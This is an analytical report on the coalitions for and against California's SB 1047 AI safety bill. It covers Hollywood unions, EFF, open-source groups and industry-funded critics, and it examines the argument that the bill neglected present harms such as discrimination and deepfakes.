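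In his own posts, Ruffalo gave a wider range of reasons than the artists' letter he had signed. The Daily Dot reported that he warned on Instagram of terrorist attacks, stolen jobs and deepfakes. After the veto, he and Gordon-Levitt wrote an essay for Time, *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*. They said AI was already threatening actors' livelihoods and other industries would be next, but people who looked into the research would find risks "even more alarming" than job loss. They compared AI companies to the chemical manufacturers that had blocked rules on "forever chemicals", long-lasting pollutants now present in water, soil and people's bodies.

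The positions of SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation are harder to interpret, because the committee lists record them without reasons. The bill did offer each group something, since labour organisations might have helped plan CalCompute and community groups might have used it. Wiener had told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that such wider access would help make large AI systems fit the needs of California communities. These benefits were small even before the August amendments. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that SEIU also backed SB 53 a year later, so its support for SB 1047 was probably more than a favour to the sponsors.

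Safety groups and unions both used the word "existential" about AI but meant different things by it. Safety groups meant human extinction or a permanent loss of control. SAG-AFTRA used "existential threat" in 2024 about video game companies using AI to exploit performers' work and likenesses. The California Federation of Labor Unions called AI "the biggest existential threat facing working Americans today" at an event about protecting jobs, as CalMatters reported in *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance* (2026). The Federation's legislative work on AI has concentrated on the workplace. For example, it has campaigned for a bill to stop "robot bosses" from firing workers without human oversight, according to the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions.

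### SAG-AFTRA's own bills

In 2024, SAG-AFTRA did far more for two other bills, both on digital replicas (computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness), than it did for SB 1047.

AB 2602, which covered living performers, banned certain contract terms that would let an employer use a replica in place of work the performer could have done in person. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* reports that the ban applied if the contract did not specify how the employer would use the replica and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. SAG-AFTRA's own summary makes the bill sound stricter, as if a contract needed both a reasonably specific description and proper representation. AB 1836 required the consent of a dead performer's estate before anyone used a replica of the performer's voice or likeness, and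 it removed exemptions that film and television had under the older law.

Crabtree-Ireland called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities", and the union said much the same of AB 1836. The union sponsored both bills, according to Screen Daily, and helped draft AB 2602. Jodi Long, a SAG-AFTRA vice-president, testified for AB 1836 before the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Fisher lobbied the governor's office. For SB 1047, by contrast, the union wrote to Newsom and called for support on social media after the legislature had finished with the bill, too late to influence its text. Its leaders then signed the artists' letter.

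The two replica bills were also much less controversial. The Senate passed AB 2602 37 to 1, and Newsom signed both bills on 17 September at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles, with the union's leaders beside him.

The artists released their letter a week later, so they had to explain why they wanted another AI law. They wrote that they were "genuinely grateful" for the replica bills, but that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone". This was a fair description, since actors stood to gain no more from the bill than anyone else. By describing it this way, the artists also pre-empted the suspicion that Hollywood was only looking after itself.

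In private, some artists felt Newsom had "played them", an anonymous person in touch with them told Lovely. They suspected that he had signed the replica bills with great ceremony to make people think he had dealt with AI, and would then veto the bill several of them called "the big one". Others trusted him to sign it. If the source was right, at least some artists thought SB 1047 was more important than the bills their own union had written.

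### Why support a bill that did not protect their members?

The 2023 strike is the obvious explanation for SAG-AFTRA's support. Its members stopped work for 118 days, and the use of AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement. The studios eventually agreed to get performers' informed consent before making digital replicas of them, and to pay for using the replicas. Jason George, an actor and union board member who had been on the negotiating team, told Lovely that performers were so vocal about AI because they were "the canaries in the coal mine". SAG-AFTRA's video game performers were on strike over AI in late August 2024, while legislators were voting on SB 1047.

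The strikes left the union with leaders who understood AI as a political issue and members who were used to campaigning about it. But the strike settlement and the replica bills already addressed performers' main grievances, and neither gave the union a reason to care about biological weapons. The strikes also don't explain why NOW, SEIU or the Latino Community Foundation supported the bill. Going on strike over AI was not enough to make a union a prominent supporter, since the Writers Guild had done so too and was not one.

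The whistleblower provisions are a weaker explanation. They went further than existing law, which mainly protected workers who reported illegal conduct, as The Markup explained in *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Unions generally like rules that stop employers from punishing workers who speak up, so the provisions may have made the bill easier for them to support. But the provisions protected people at AI developers, and few actors or service workers would have used them. NAVA's letter does not mention them, and Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt gave them two words in a list of what the bill would have done.

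Alliance building explains NOW's support rather better. Nunes told Lovely that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable, and Lovely thought that groups such as NOW saw strategic value in joining the coalition. NAVA's president and his co-signatory wrote that they stood with the "public interest, civil society, youth organizations" calling for the bill. They asked for AB 2013 in the same letter, linking the safety bill to one that could help voice actors learn something about how companies had trained their models. There is no sign that safety groups formally promised to campaign on replicas or deepfakes in return for support on SB 1047. If they had, the unions would presumably have joined before the final vote, when their help was more useful.

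Most of these supporters wanted somebody to regulate AI companies. Sean Astin, an actor and SAG-AFTRA board member, perhaps said this most clearly in a personal letter to Newsom. He wanted SB 1047 because no other bill tried to regulate "the largest of the large language models" or the computing clusters that giant companies used. AB 2602 mainly restrained employers, such as film studios, that wanted to replace performers. It placed no duties on a company like OpenAI for building a powerful model. SB 1047 filled that gap for people who thought AI developers were reckless, even if its list of harms did not include the ones they faced themselves.

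Adam McKay, a film director who signed the artists' letter, similarly objected that "massive for-profit tech companies" were deploying advanced AI with very little oversight. NOW's reaction to the veto was also mostly about corporate power. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, Nunes accused the governor of siding with Big Tech and recalled how people had used social media as "a weapon of hate" against women and minorities. She did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, although she had stressed the experts' warnings to Newsom two and a half weeks earlier. Distrust of technology companies was therefore probably at least as important to NOW as catastrophic risk.

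The fear of catastrophe still appears to have been sincere. George compared Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt continued to argue about catastrophic risk after the bill had failed. Distrust of the companies also made the experts' warnings easier to believe, because the people who dismissed those warnings were often, as the two actors pointed out, the ones who expected to make the most money.

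### Who recruited the artists?

Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who had helped write the September poll, thought the artists' support was shallow. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk. He said that some even dismissed the risk and that the members were really motivated by a general dislike of technology, especially AI.

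Lovely's anonymous source described the signatories as much better informed. The source said that one of them had written the letter, and that many had read the whole bill and formed opinions on particular sections. Neither witness was neutral, since Ball had opposed the bill and the source was close to the celebrities campaigning for it.

Their accounts of how the letter came about are compatible, because Encode Justice could have found many of the signatories and left the writing to one of them. The sponsors were certainly looking for famous supporters. On a campaign page headed *Help spread the word!*, they asked creators and influencers to record short videos for the bill, and offered talking points, a draft script and feedback. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of the bill before the letter appeared. According to Deadline's report, the letter also repeated the sponsors'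 figure of 77 per cent public support, so whoever wrote it had probably seen campaign material. After the veto, the sponsors offered journalists interviews with Ruffalo, Astin, George and two other SAG-AFTRA leaders.

Ball's view of their motives is less convincing. It partly fits the comedian Adam Conover, who called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing" in a video supporting the bill. But Conover also said that the billionaires in charge of the industry were creating real risks and doing too little to prevent them, which is an argument for regulating the industry. George said he was "not afraid of AI" and just wanted guardrails. The artists wrote in a public letter that they believed in AI's "dazzling potential" to do good, although they would probably have said so in public whatever they thought.

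A few of the artists had a longer interest in AI safety. Astral Codex Ten described Gordon-Levitt as a long-time effective altruist. His wife, Tasha McCauley, was one of the OpenAI board members who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The blog also said that SAG-AFTRA's letter sounded as though the union would support almost any law against AI, however distant from its own concerns, while the artists' letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk.

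The union's record does not support the first half of that reading, that it would back anything that might hurt AI. SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other state and federal AI bills in 2024, mostly about entertainment issues such as replicas, deepfakes and copyright. According to Lovely, SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had ever endorsed outside its own industry. It would have had plenty of earlier opportunities to support bills that might hurt AI.

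## Which nonprofit groups objected, and to which provisions?

The nonprofit groups that objected to SB 1047 campaigned separately and wanted different things. Digital-rights groups objected to the bill's vague terms and to giving the state access to customer records. Open-source organisations objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with software they had released for free. Market-oriented and industry-funded groups opposed nearly all of the bill. Wiener amended it so often that some objections were out of date within weeks, so it matters which version was current when each group wrote.

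### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties online and has more than 30,000 donors and members. On 26 March 2024, a week before the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill, EFF's Hayley Tsukayama wrote to the committee's chair to give the group's position as "support if amended" (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2024). But EFF asked Wiener to remove everything except CalCompute, which would have cut most of the bill.

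EFF thought SB 1047 had too many goals for one bill and that its focus on catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. It also feared that only the richest companies could work out how to comply. This fear had more basis in March than later. The early text covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of training cost, so it might eventually have covered small developers as training got cheaper. By June the bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it cost over $100 million.

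Much of EFF's letter was about undefined terms. The bill counted a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a reportable safety incident, unless a user had requested the behavior. The bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior", and EFF asked why behavior requested by a user was exempt. The list of dangerous capabilities ended with a catch-all for other threats of "comparable severity". EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, by what measure and with whose input.

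These were fair criticisms, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had similar doubts, calling the language on developers' obligations "arguably overly vague". Wiener told them he had deliberately left the rules on outside safety guidance open because nobody could yet specify the right guidelines in detail, but he promised to make the bill clearer. By June both phrases EFF had singled out were gone. The catch-all stayed in the final text, so the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that a harm was severe enough.

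EFF was less accurate about criminal penalties. It objected to "criminal penalties" for developers who turned out to be wrong in making a "positive safety determination", the March text's term for a developer's sworn finding that it could rule out hazardous capabilities. EFF saw this as punishing people for failing to predict the future. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary sympathetic to the bill, points out that perjury in California means deliberately stating as true something one knows is false. Wiener gave the same answer to other critics that summer, writing that "good faith mistakes are not perjury".

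The letter's point about honest mistakes was stronger. A developer that wrongly judged its model safe would still have complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. EFF noted that problems might take longer than that to appear, and some developers would not have released their models by then.

In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the advance safety finding, by then called the limited duty exemption, along with the grace period. Developers still had to certify under penalty of perjury that they had followed the law. In August Wiener removed the perjury penalty, leaving the ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubted that this would change much, since prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and convictions are rarer still. But it acknowledged that some people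 had worried that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against developers.

EFF also borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file, is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment. The model that writes the email doesn't have access to the link or attachment, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. This is a good argument against expecting a model to recognise every misuse, but a weak one against SB 1047. Even the March text counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, and criminals were writing phishing emails long before such models existed.

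### Customer records and the power to shut models down

EFF objected on privacy grounds to the know-your-customer rule, which gave the state access to cluster operators' customer records. These included credit card or account numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and the date and time of each customer's access to the cluster. EFF complained that the bill was unclear about how state agencies could demand this information, and the text did not require them to get a court order.

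Wiener defended the rule at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he said that if somebody was buying enough computing power to train a massive model, the cloud provider "should at least know who's actually making those purchases". He had earlier told Senate staff that the rule would help stop misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". These arguments support requiring a company to know its customers, but they do not explain why the Attorney General should be able to see the records without asking a judge.

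Later amendments did little to meet this objection. They kept the rule, though removing the Frontier Model Division left one fewer agency with access to the records. Few individuals would have appeared in those records, because the rule applied only to very large customers and the final text accepted a corporate contact. EFF's concern was therefore mostly one of principle, but it was reasonable for a civil-liberties group to raise it.

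EFF's letter also warned of "troublesome government control" over models with lawful uses, because cluster operators had to be able to shut a model down. The March text required this capability "in the event of an emergency" without saying who could declare one. Another part of the bill let the Attorney General ask a court to order a shutdown, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a limit EFF did not mention. But the June amendments broadened the provision EFF had criticised by deleting the reference to an emergency from the operators' duty.

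EFF liked one part of the bill, the public computing cluster called CalCompute. It thought the cluster could protect privacy and offer an alternative to a market that only large companies could afford to enter. But it wanted California to pay for the cluster in full, so that it would not depend on the companies it was competing with. The June text still allowed private donations, and in August Wiener reduced the cluster to a plan without guaranteed funding. EFF had also asked for ongoing public input to guard against industry capture. The five-member board that the Assembly committee added in June had seats for industry, academia and the open-source community, but none specifically for civil-liberties or consumer groups.

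### Oakland Privacy and the ACLU

Oakland Privacy, a volunteer group that campaigns against government surveillance, took the same position as EFF, but the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not give the group's reasons. The group probably objected to the know-your-customer rule, because that provision was closest to its usual work, but it may also have had other objections. In 2025 it supported SB 53, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that bill.

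EFF restated its position at the June hearing, where its representative, Danielle Kando-Kaiser, spoke among a line of opponents. Wiener had accepted the committee's amendments a few minutes earlier, so it is unclear from EFF's statement whether the group thought the amendments had improved the bill.

There is no sign that either group moved to full support or opposition before the veto. By then EFF had some reason to like the bill more, because the perjury penalty was gone, and some reason to like it less, because CalCompute had shrunk. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which often works on surveillance bills in Sacramento, is on neither the April nor the June list and seems to have taken no public position. The Chamber of Progress listed the bill's opponents on a campaign page but did not include the ACLU, EFF or Oakland Privacy, though it presumably would have wanted to.

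### The open-source organisations

On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all promote open-source AI, wrote to Wiener. They praised CalCompute and said they supported effective regulation, but they wanted changes to the bill's "fundamental structure" (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, 2024). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is owned by a nonprofit foundation, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that builds and releases language models. Hugging Face is a company whose website many developers use to publish their models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome as well as a principled one.

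The signatories of the open-source letter asked Wiener to explain what he meant by "reasonable assurance". The bill required developers to provide it, but specified only that it did not mean full or practical certainty. A week later, Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care". Brookings thought this made the duty less demanding but easier to interpret, because courts had been applying the standard for hundreds of years. The letter may have contributed to the change, but Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, emphasised Anthropic's influence. Wiener told Zeff that earlier amendments had already accommodated "the unique needs of the open source community".

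The three organisations also thought the bill required developers to vouch for things they could not control. They compared an AI model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison makes the bill sound much broader than it was, since a ransom note falls far short of a critical harm. But a developer that lets anyone download a model loses control of it, and the organisations were right that this makes some safeguards very hard to maintain.

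Third, they objected to the Frontier Model Division's power to change the computing threshold, and warned that ordinary progress would soon carry startups and universities past the existing one. This was mostly wrong for new models, because startups and universities would still have fallen below the $100 million cost threshold. The warning made more sense for fine-tuning, since the June text set no minimum cost for it. The final text covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million.

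The letter asked for a legal duty to update the threshold regularly, in consultation with academia, civil society, business and the open-source community. The June text already required yearly updates and input from most of these groups, though it did not name civil society. But the text did not require the Division to exempt models that had proved harmless. The August amendments did not resolve this narrower objection. They gave the power over thresholds to the Board of Frontier Models. Brookings noted that the board could raise the thresholds if they became a problem, but it was not required to do so.

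Finally, the organisations said the bill's definition of open source was too narrow, because many developers release models with some legal or technical limits on their use. They suggested writing a better definition with the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard one for software. The bill's definition seems to have had little effect on who had to comply. In the June text, the provisions that mentioned open-source developers mainly gave them a seat on the board, an advisory committee, guidance on testing and possible tax credits.

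### What happened to the kill switch?

The three organisations did not mention the shutdown duty, although it had alarmed many open-source developers. Early versions of the bill required developers to be able to shut down all copies of a covered model. By June the bill exempted some licensed copies, but the California Chamber of Commerce called the wording "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The committee's amendments then limited the duty to unmodified copies and other derivatives that the developer controlled, and committee staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

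The June wording was still somewhat unclear. It limited the duty for "derivatives" but applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, publicly opposed the bill after this amendment, arguing that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. Brookings considered whether this was a misrepresentation and found the case ambiguous, since a careful reader could have taken the text either way. Wiener removed the ambiguity in August by applying the limit to both.

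It was still unclear what a developer owed the public when it released a powerful model openly. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a future model could help someone build a biological weapon, a jury might well decide that its developer had not taken reasonable care by releasing it without restrictions. SB 1047 could therefore have discouraged some open releases even after all its amendments. Supporters could reply that existing negligence law might lead to the same result, and that such a dangerous model should not be freely available anyway. The open-source groups' objection was strongest for models whose danger was uncertain, because a cautious company might keep them closed.

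Wiener repeatedly said he valued open source, and the three organisations quoted him as calling it "a critical driver of innovation and security in the software world". He was less patient with the bill's commercial opponents. He published a letter accusing the startup incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of making inflammatory statements, and a few days later told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

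Mozilla still objected to the bill after it was amended. As the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but said that the board's control over thresholds could still harm open-source developers, startups and researchers. It asked the governor to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks", which seems to have required a veto, although Mozilla did not use that word.

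More broadly, Mozilla, which said it had fought Big Tech for more than 25 years, feared that SB 1047 would help a few large companies close off AI as they had tried to close off the early internet. Economic Security California Action had sponsored the bill out of almost the same fear. It relied on public rules and a public computing cluster as the main check on the largest companies, while Mozilla relied on models that anyone could download and build on.

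### Market-oriented and industry-funded groups

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, published a joint letter from organisations and individuals asking Wiener to substantially change or withdraw the bill. The signatories included the American Consumer Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), which also posted the letter in June. EFF and Mozilla spoke favourably of CalCompute, but the joint letter did not mention it.

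R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* first objects to the limited duty exemption, which the signatories claimed forced developers to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. In fact, a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train its model if it took the bill's precautions. Senate staff had explained this in April about the earlier version, adding that most developers would probably be unable to claim such an exemption before training. The objection became irrelevant in June, when the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption.

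The signatories also worried that fees and compliance work might drive AI companies out of California, which was short of money and relied heavily on taxing capital gains. They did not estimate how many companies would leave. Committee staff thought the requirements were "not onerous", because developers of the largest models already claimed to do similar safety work. Wiener later dropped the Division that the fees were meant to fund.

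The letter's signatories also criticized the $100 million threshold. They said that the cost of a training run was not always clear and that the threshold would give the state a reason to go through companies' accounts. They added that the price of computing falls quickly. One company might be regulated for a model that cost just over the threshold, while a rival that trained an equally powerful one for less six months later would not be. The bill partly addressed the first problem by using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, but it did not solve the second.

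Mozilla and its partners feared that progress would bring more and more small developers under the bill, while R Street's coalition thought it would let later developers out. The coalition had read the dollar threshold more accurately, but its complaint could equally have supported a stricter bill.

The signatories conceded that SB 1047 would not ban any existing model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier, because developers would face criminal and civil liability for other people's actions. The criminal liability disappeared with the perjury penalty in August, but the civil liability remained. The letter also named the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, as a supporter of open-source AI, but that support did not make the think tank an opponent of SB 1047.

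Technology companies including Amazon, Apple and Google fund the Chamber of Progress, and all of them had an interest in how states regulated AI. In an April 2024 letter, the Chamber of Progress (2024) said that the bill would freeze "model innovation in its place". It also accused Wiener of making developers write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. Senate staff answered that AI industry leaders had themselves publicly warned of such dangers.

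The Chamber's more technical objection was that the bill treated derivative models (copies or modified versions of existing ones) more leniently than new models, which it said would protect the largest companies from new competitors. The Assembly committee's staff found a different problem with derivatives. A developer could train a model, copy it to another set of machines and avoid most of the bill's duties, because the copy counted as a derivative. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both the original and the copy. This made the bill stricter, and the Chamber continued to oppose it.

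Chamber of Progress' campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, focused on perjury, which can carry up to four years in prison in California. It quoted Dean Ball's example of a hacker who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email and then breaks into a wastewater plant. Ball thought the model's developer might face a perjury investigation. The example is weak because the developer would not have lied to anyone and, as with the example in EFF's letter, a covered model would not have made the attack much easier to carry out or much harder to prevent.

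The page also argued that the bill violated the First Amendment because computer code is speech and California would be restraining it in advance. The two Supreme Court cases it cited concerned indecent material on the internet and violent video games, so neither settled whether a state could require safety tests for AI models. No amendment addressed this argument, and because the bill was vetoed, no court had to rule on it. EFF did not make the argument in its letter, although its lawyers had persuaded a federal court in the 1990s that source code is protected speech.

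Both the Chamber and R Street's coalition argued that the bill would likely hurt startups. Brookings called this perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation of SB 1047, because the main duties applied only to companies that spent a great deal on computing. At the June hearing, a witness from a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego opposed the bill but admitted that it would not cover his firm's model. He argued, more defensibly, that small firms build on large models and would suffer if developers withdrew them or invested less. The extent of that harm is hard to estimate because it depends on how the largest developers would have responded.

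### Complaints about the amendments themselves

The August amendments drew objections from both sides of the debate. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, said that Wiener had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only" by renaming it the Board of Frontier Models. In fact, the board had been in the bill since June as the Division's supervisor. It kept the power to change the computing thresholds, which was the power Mozilla most disliked, but the amendments removed much of the Division's wider role.

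A commentary in Tech Policy Press made the opposite complaint, that business pressure had "effectively" erased the bill's enforcement. Its main example was that the Attorney General could no longer sue a careless developer until a model had caused harm. The commentary compared this to waiting for an oil spill before holding a drilling company to account. This overstated the change, because the Attorney General could also seek the large penalties over an imminent threat and could still seek an order to comply. Even so, Brookings agreed that the amendments had made the bill significantly less protective, and traced the change in enforcement to a request from Anthropic.

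## What was the argument that the bill neglected present harms?

Many critics of SB 1047 thought it guarded against imagined disasters while AI was already hurting people. Their complaint combined three claims:

- lawmakers have limited attention, and catastrophic risk was taking too much of it, a problem often called crowding out;
- the bill's definition of critical harm left out discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes and job loss;
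- talk of human extinction suits AI companies.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, a bill could ignore discrimination without making it harder to pass a law against discrimination.

The complaint that fears of extinction drew attention away from present harms predated the bill. The extinction warnings of 2023 sharpened a quarrel between two camps that *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) calls "doomers" and "ethicists". The ethicists dismissed the fear of extinction as hype, or as a trick by technology companies to distract people from the damage their products were doing. Many doomers thought that damage trivial compared with what they feared. The ethicists' concerns about labour, race and the environment were close to those of the left, while many doomers were closer to libertarians in the technology industry or to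 national security hawks. In a November 2023 speech quoted in *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ayrapetyan, 2024), Vice President Kamala Harris argued that present harms could be "existential" too, asking whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

### Who said this about SB 1047?

People's positions in that quarrel did not reliably predict their views of this bill. Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), came closest to the ethicists' position. She told CalMatters (2024), after the legislature had passed the bill, that it showed lawmakers were focusing too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She would have preferred that they consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial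 discrimination, and setting standards for potentially discriminatory technology used by government contractors. She said SB 1047 "got the most noise for God knows what reason". She did not say in the article whether Newsom should veto it.

Samantha Gordon of TechEquity was just as worried about discrimination but liked the bill more. Her group had lobbied unsuccessfully for a separate bill against discriminatory algorithms. She thought California's AI rules still had "gaping holes", but she told CalMatters that the passage of SB 1047 was important progress. TechEquity had not registered a position in the spring, so her comments are the best evidence of its view. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, went further after the veto. Its director, Nicole Gill, called the governor's decision "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in the group's *Statement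 on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024).

Two of the best-known names on the ethics side, the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru, seem to have made no public statement about SB 1047. AI Now is a research group critical of the technology industry, and Gebru founded DAIR after leaving Google. Their positions on the bill can't be reliably inferred from their general views, since Hanna and Gordon had similar concerns and judged the bill differently.

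### Did catastrophe compete with other harms for attention?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was early to argue that SB 1047 drew attention away from present harms. It told senators in a March 2024 letter that focusing on long-term catastrophe "unfortunately pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". EFF made the point in one sentence of a letter mostly about vague terms, privacy and CalCompute, and did not name a harm or a bill that had lost attention as a result.

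The claim is still plausible, because legislators, their staff and the groups that lobby them have limited time. An algorithm that rejects individual tenants is also a less dramatic news story than a biological weapon. Ayrapetyan, a research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote that with so much national attention on SB 1047, other important AI bills had gone largely unnoticed. Her examples included bills on election deepfakes and training data, though Newsom still signed at least three of the bills she named.

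Ayrapetyan did not blame SB 1047 for California's struggle to regulate automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. She thought the technology was hard to regulate because so many sectors used it, and lawmakers lacked the expertise to understand all those uses. Existing privacy laws also gave people some protection. Ayrapetyan therefore supports the view that SB 1047 took publicity from other bills, but gives little reason to think it stopped them from becoming law.

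Other critics worried about what would happen after the bill passed. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to disclose more about their training data. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they feared that lawmakers would think the bill "took care of all that" and neglect AI in later sessions. But their main complaint was that the August amendments had left the bill too weak. They had admired the original version, although it did not deal with training data either.

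Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who is highly critical of generative AI, shared this fear. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he imagined legislators saying, "Great, AI has been taken care of". He thought the bill too narrow, and listed bias, disinformation, defamation, invasion of privacy and threats to employment among the many other risks lawmakers needed to address. Yet he wanted Newsom to sign it. If it failed, he argued, people would conclude Big Tech always wins and "nobody will bother" to try again. If it passed and companies stayed in California, the next AI law would be easier to defend.

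Marcus's predictions that the bill would make legislators complacent and that it would encourage them are hard to reconcile. He evidently thought the encouragement would matter more. He also gave reasons to sign that were unrelated to later bills, such as the whistleblower protections and the chance that fear of lawsuits would make companies more careful. After the veto, he told KQED that the weakened bill's value had been mainly symbolic. If so, its effect on other AI laws would have depended largely on what legislators took it to mean, which is difficult to predict.

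Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, thought the complaint made little sense as a reason to oppose the bill. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) agreed that SB 1047 did not address many other AI risks, and that California and Congress should also address those. But he compared the objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them about the harms that critics said SB 1047 ignored. Wiener had made the same point as Lessig in July, telling Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, "You can’t do everything in one bill".

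Lessig's comparison is a good answer to anyone who would vote against SB 1047 simply because it left something out, but a weaker one to EFF, because it assumes that the two bills do not compete for time, money or political will. Even wildfire and flood bills might compete if they needed money from the same budget, and AI bills in Sacramento had more in common than that. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote the main bill against algorithmic discrimination. According to The Markup, she also helped add whistleblower protections to SB 1047, and any time she spent on them was time away from her own bill. A governor who worries about driving companies away may also be willing to sign only a few bills that those companies dislike.

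But some of these resources are less scarce than others. A legislator can vote for both bills. Committee staff who have learned about AI for one bill will know more when they analyse the next, and a bill that occupies the industry's lobbyists might even help the others. Lessig's count of 50 bills shows that legislators had many other AI proposals to consider, but not that each proposal got the attention it needed. EFF assumed that the bills were rivals without giving evidence, so neither side had shown much about how legislators in Sacramento divided their attention.

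The bill's sponsors denied that anyone had to choose between short-term and long-term risks. In *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter answering the bill's critics in Congress, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice called this choice a "false dichotomy" and asked for a "both/and" approach. He said that his group was also working on pornographic deepfakes, civil liberties and the use of AI in warfare. This shows that a group concerned about catastrophe can also care about other harms, but a small youth organisation still has to decide which bill to sponsor.

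Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had reported on the Hollywood campaign, conceded slightly more. In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, a post in his newsletter Obsolete, he wrote that he could not really see how SB 1047 hurt efforts to regulate immediate dangers. The best case he could think of was that it used up political capital that other efforts might have used. He doubted even this, because many of the bill's opponents had spoken well of bills on immediate harms. But an opponent can easily praise another bill while attacking this one, and such praise doesn't show that the opponent would have worked to pass the other bill.

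### What did the definition of critical harm leave out?

The argument was about whether it was a fault that SB 1047 left out most present harms. Nobody seriously disputed that it did, and Lessig, Marcus and Gandhi all said so while supporting the bill.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, was the most prominent politician to argue that SB 1047 neglected present harms. Her district covers much of Silicon Valley, and she told Wiener that she rarely gave the California legislature her views on state bills. In her letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable" ones, such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement.

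Lofgren's main reason was that she saw ample proof that AI was already causing discrimination and misinformation, but little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or help people make weapons. The study she cited for this, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, was about models that anyone can download. She also thought the science of testing models was too immature to support the bill's requirements.

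Lofgren urged the legislature to put SB 1047 aside for further study. Legislators could have addressed her complaint that the bill ignored discrimination and deepfakes by widening it or passing other bills alongside it, but she asked for neither. Her request fit better with her other objections, about open-source models and companies leaving California, which would have applied just as much to a bill that covered every harm she listed.

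On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill. They repeated her list but changed the sentence before it to complain of "extreme misuse scenarios" as well as existential risks. This described the bill more fairly, because its threshold of $500 million in damage is far short of human extinction, and two of its four kinds of critical harm mainly concern people using AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure.

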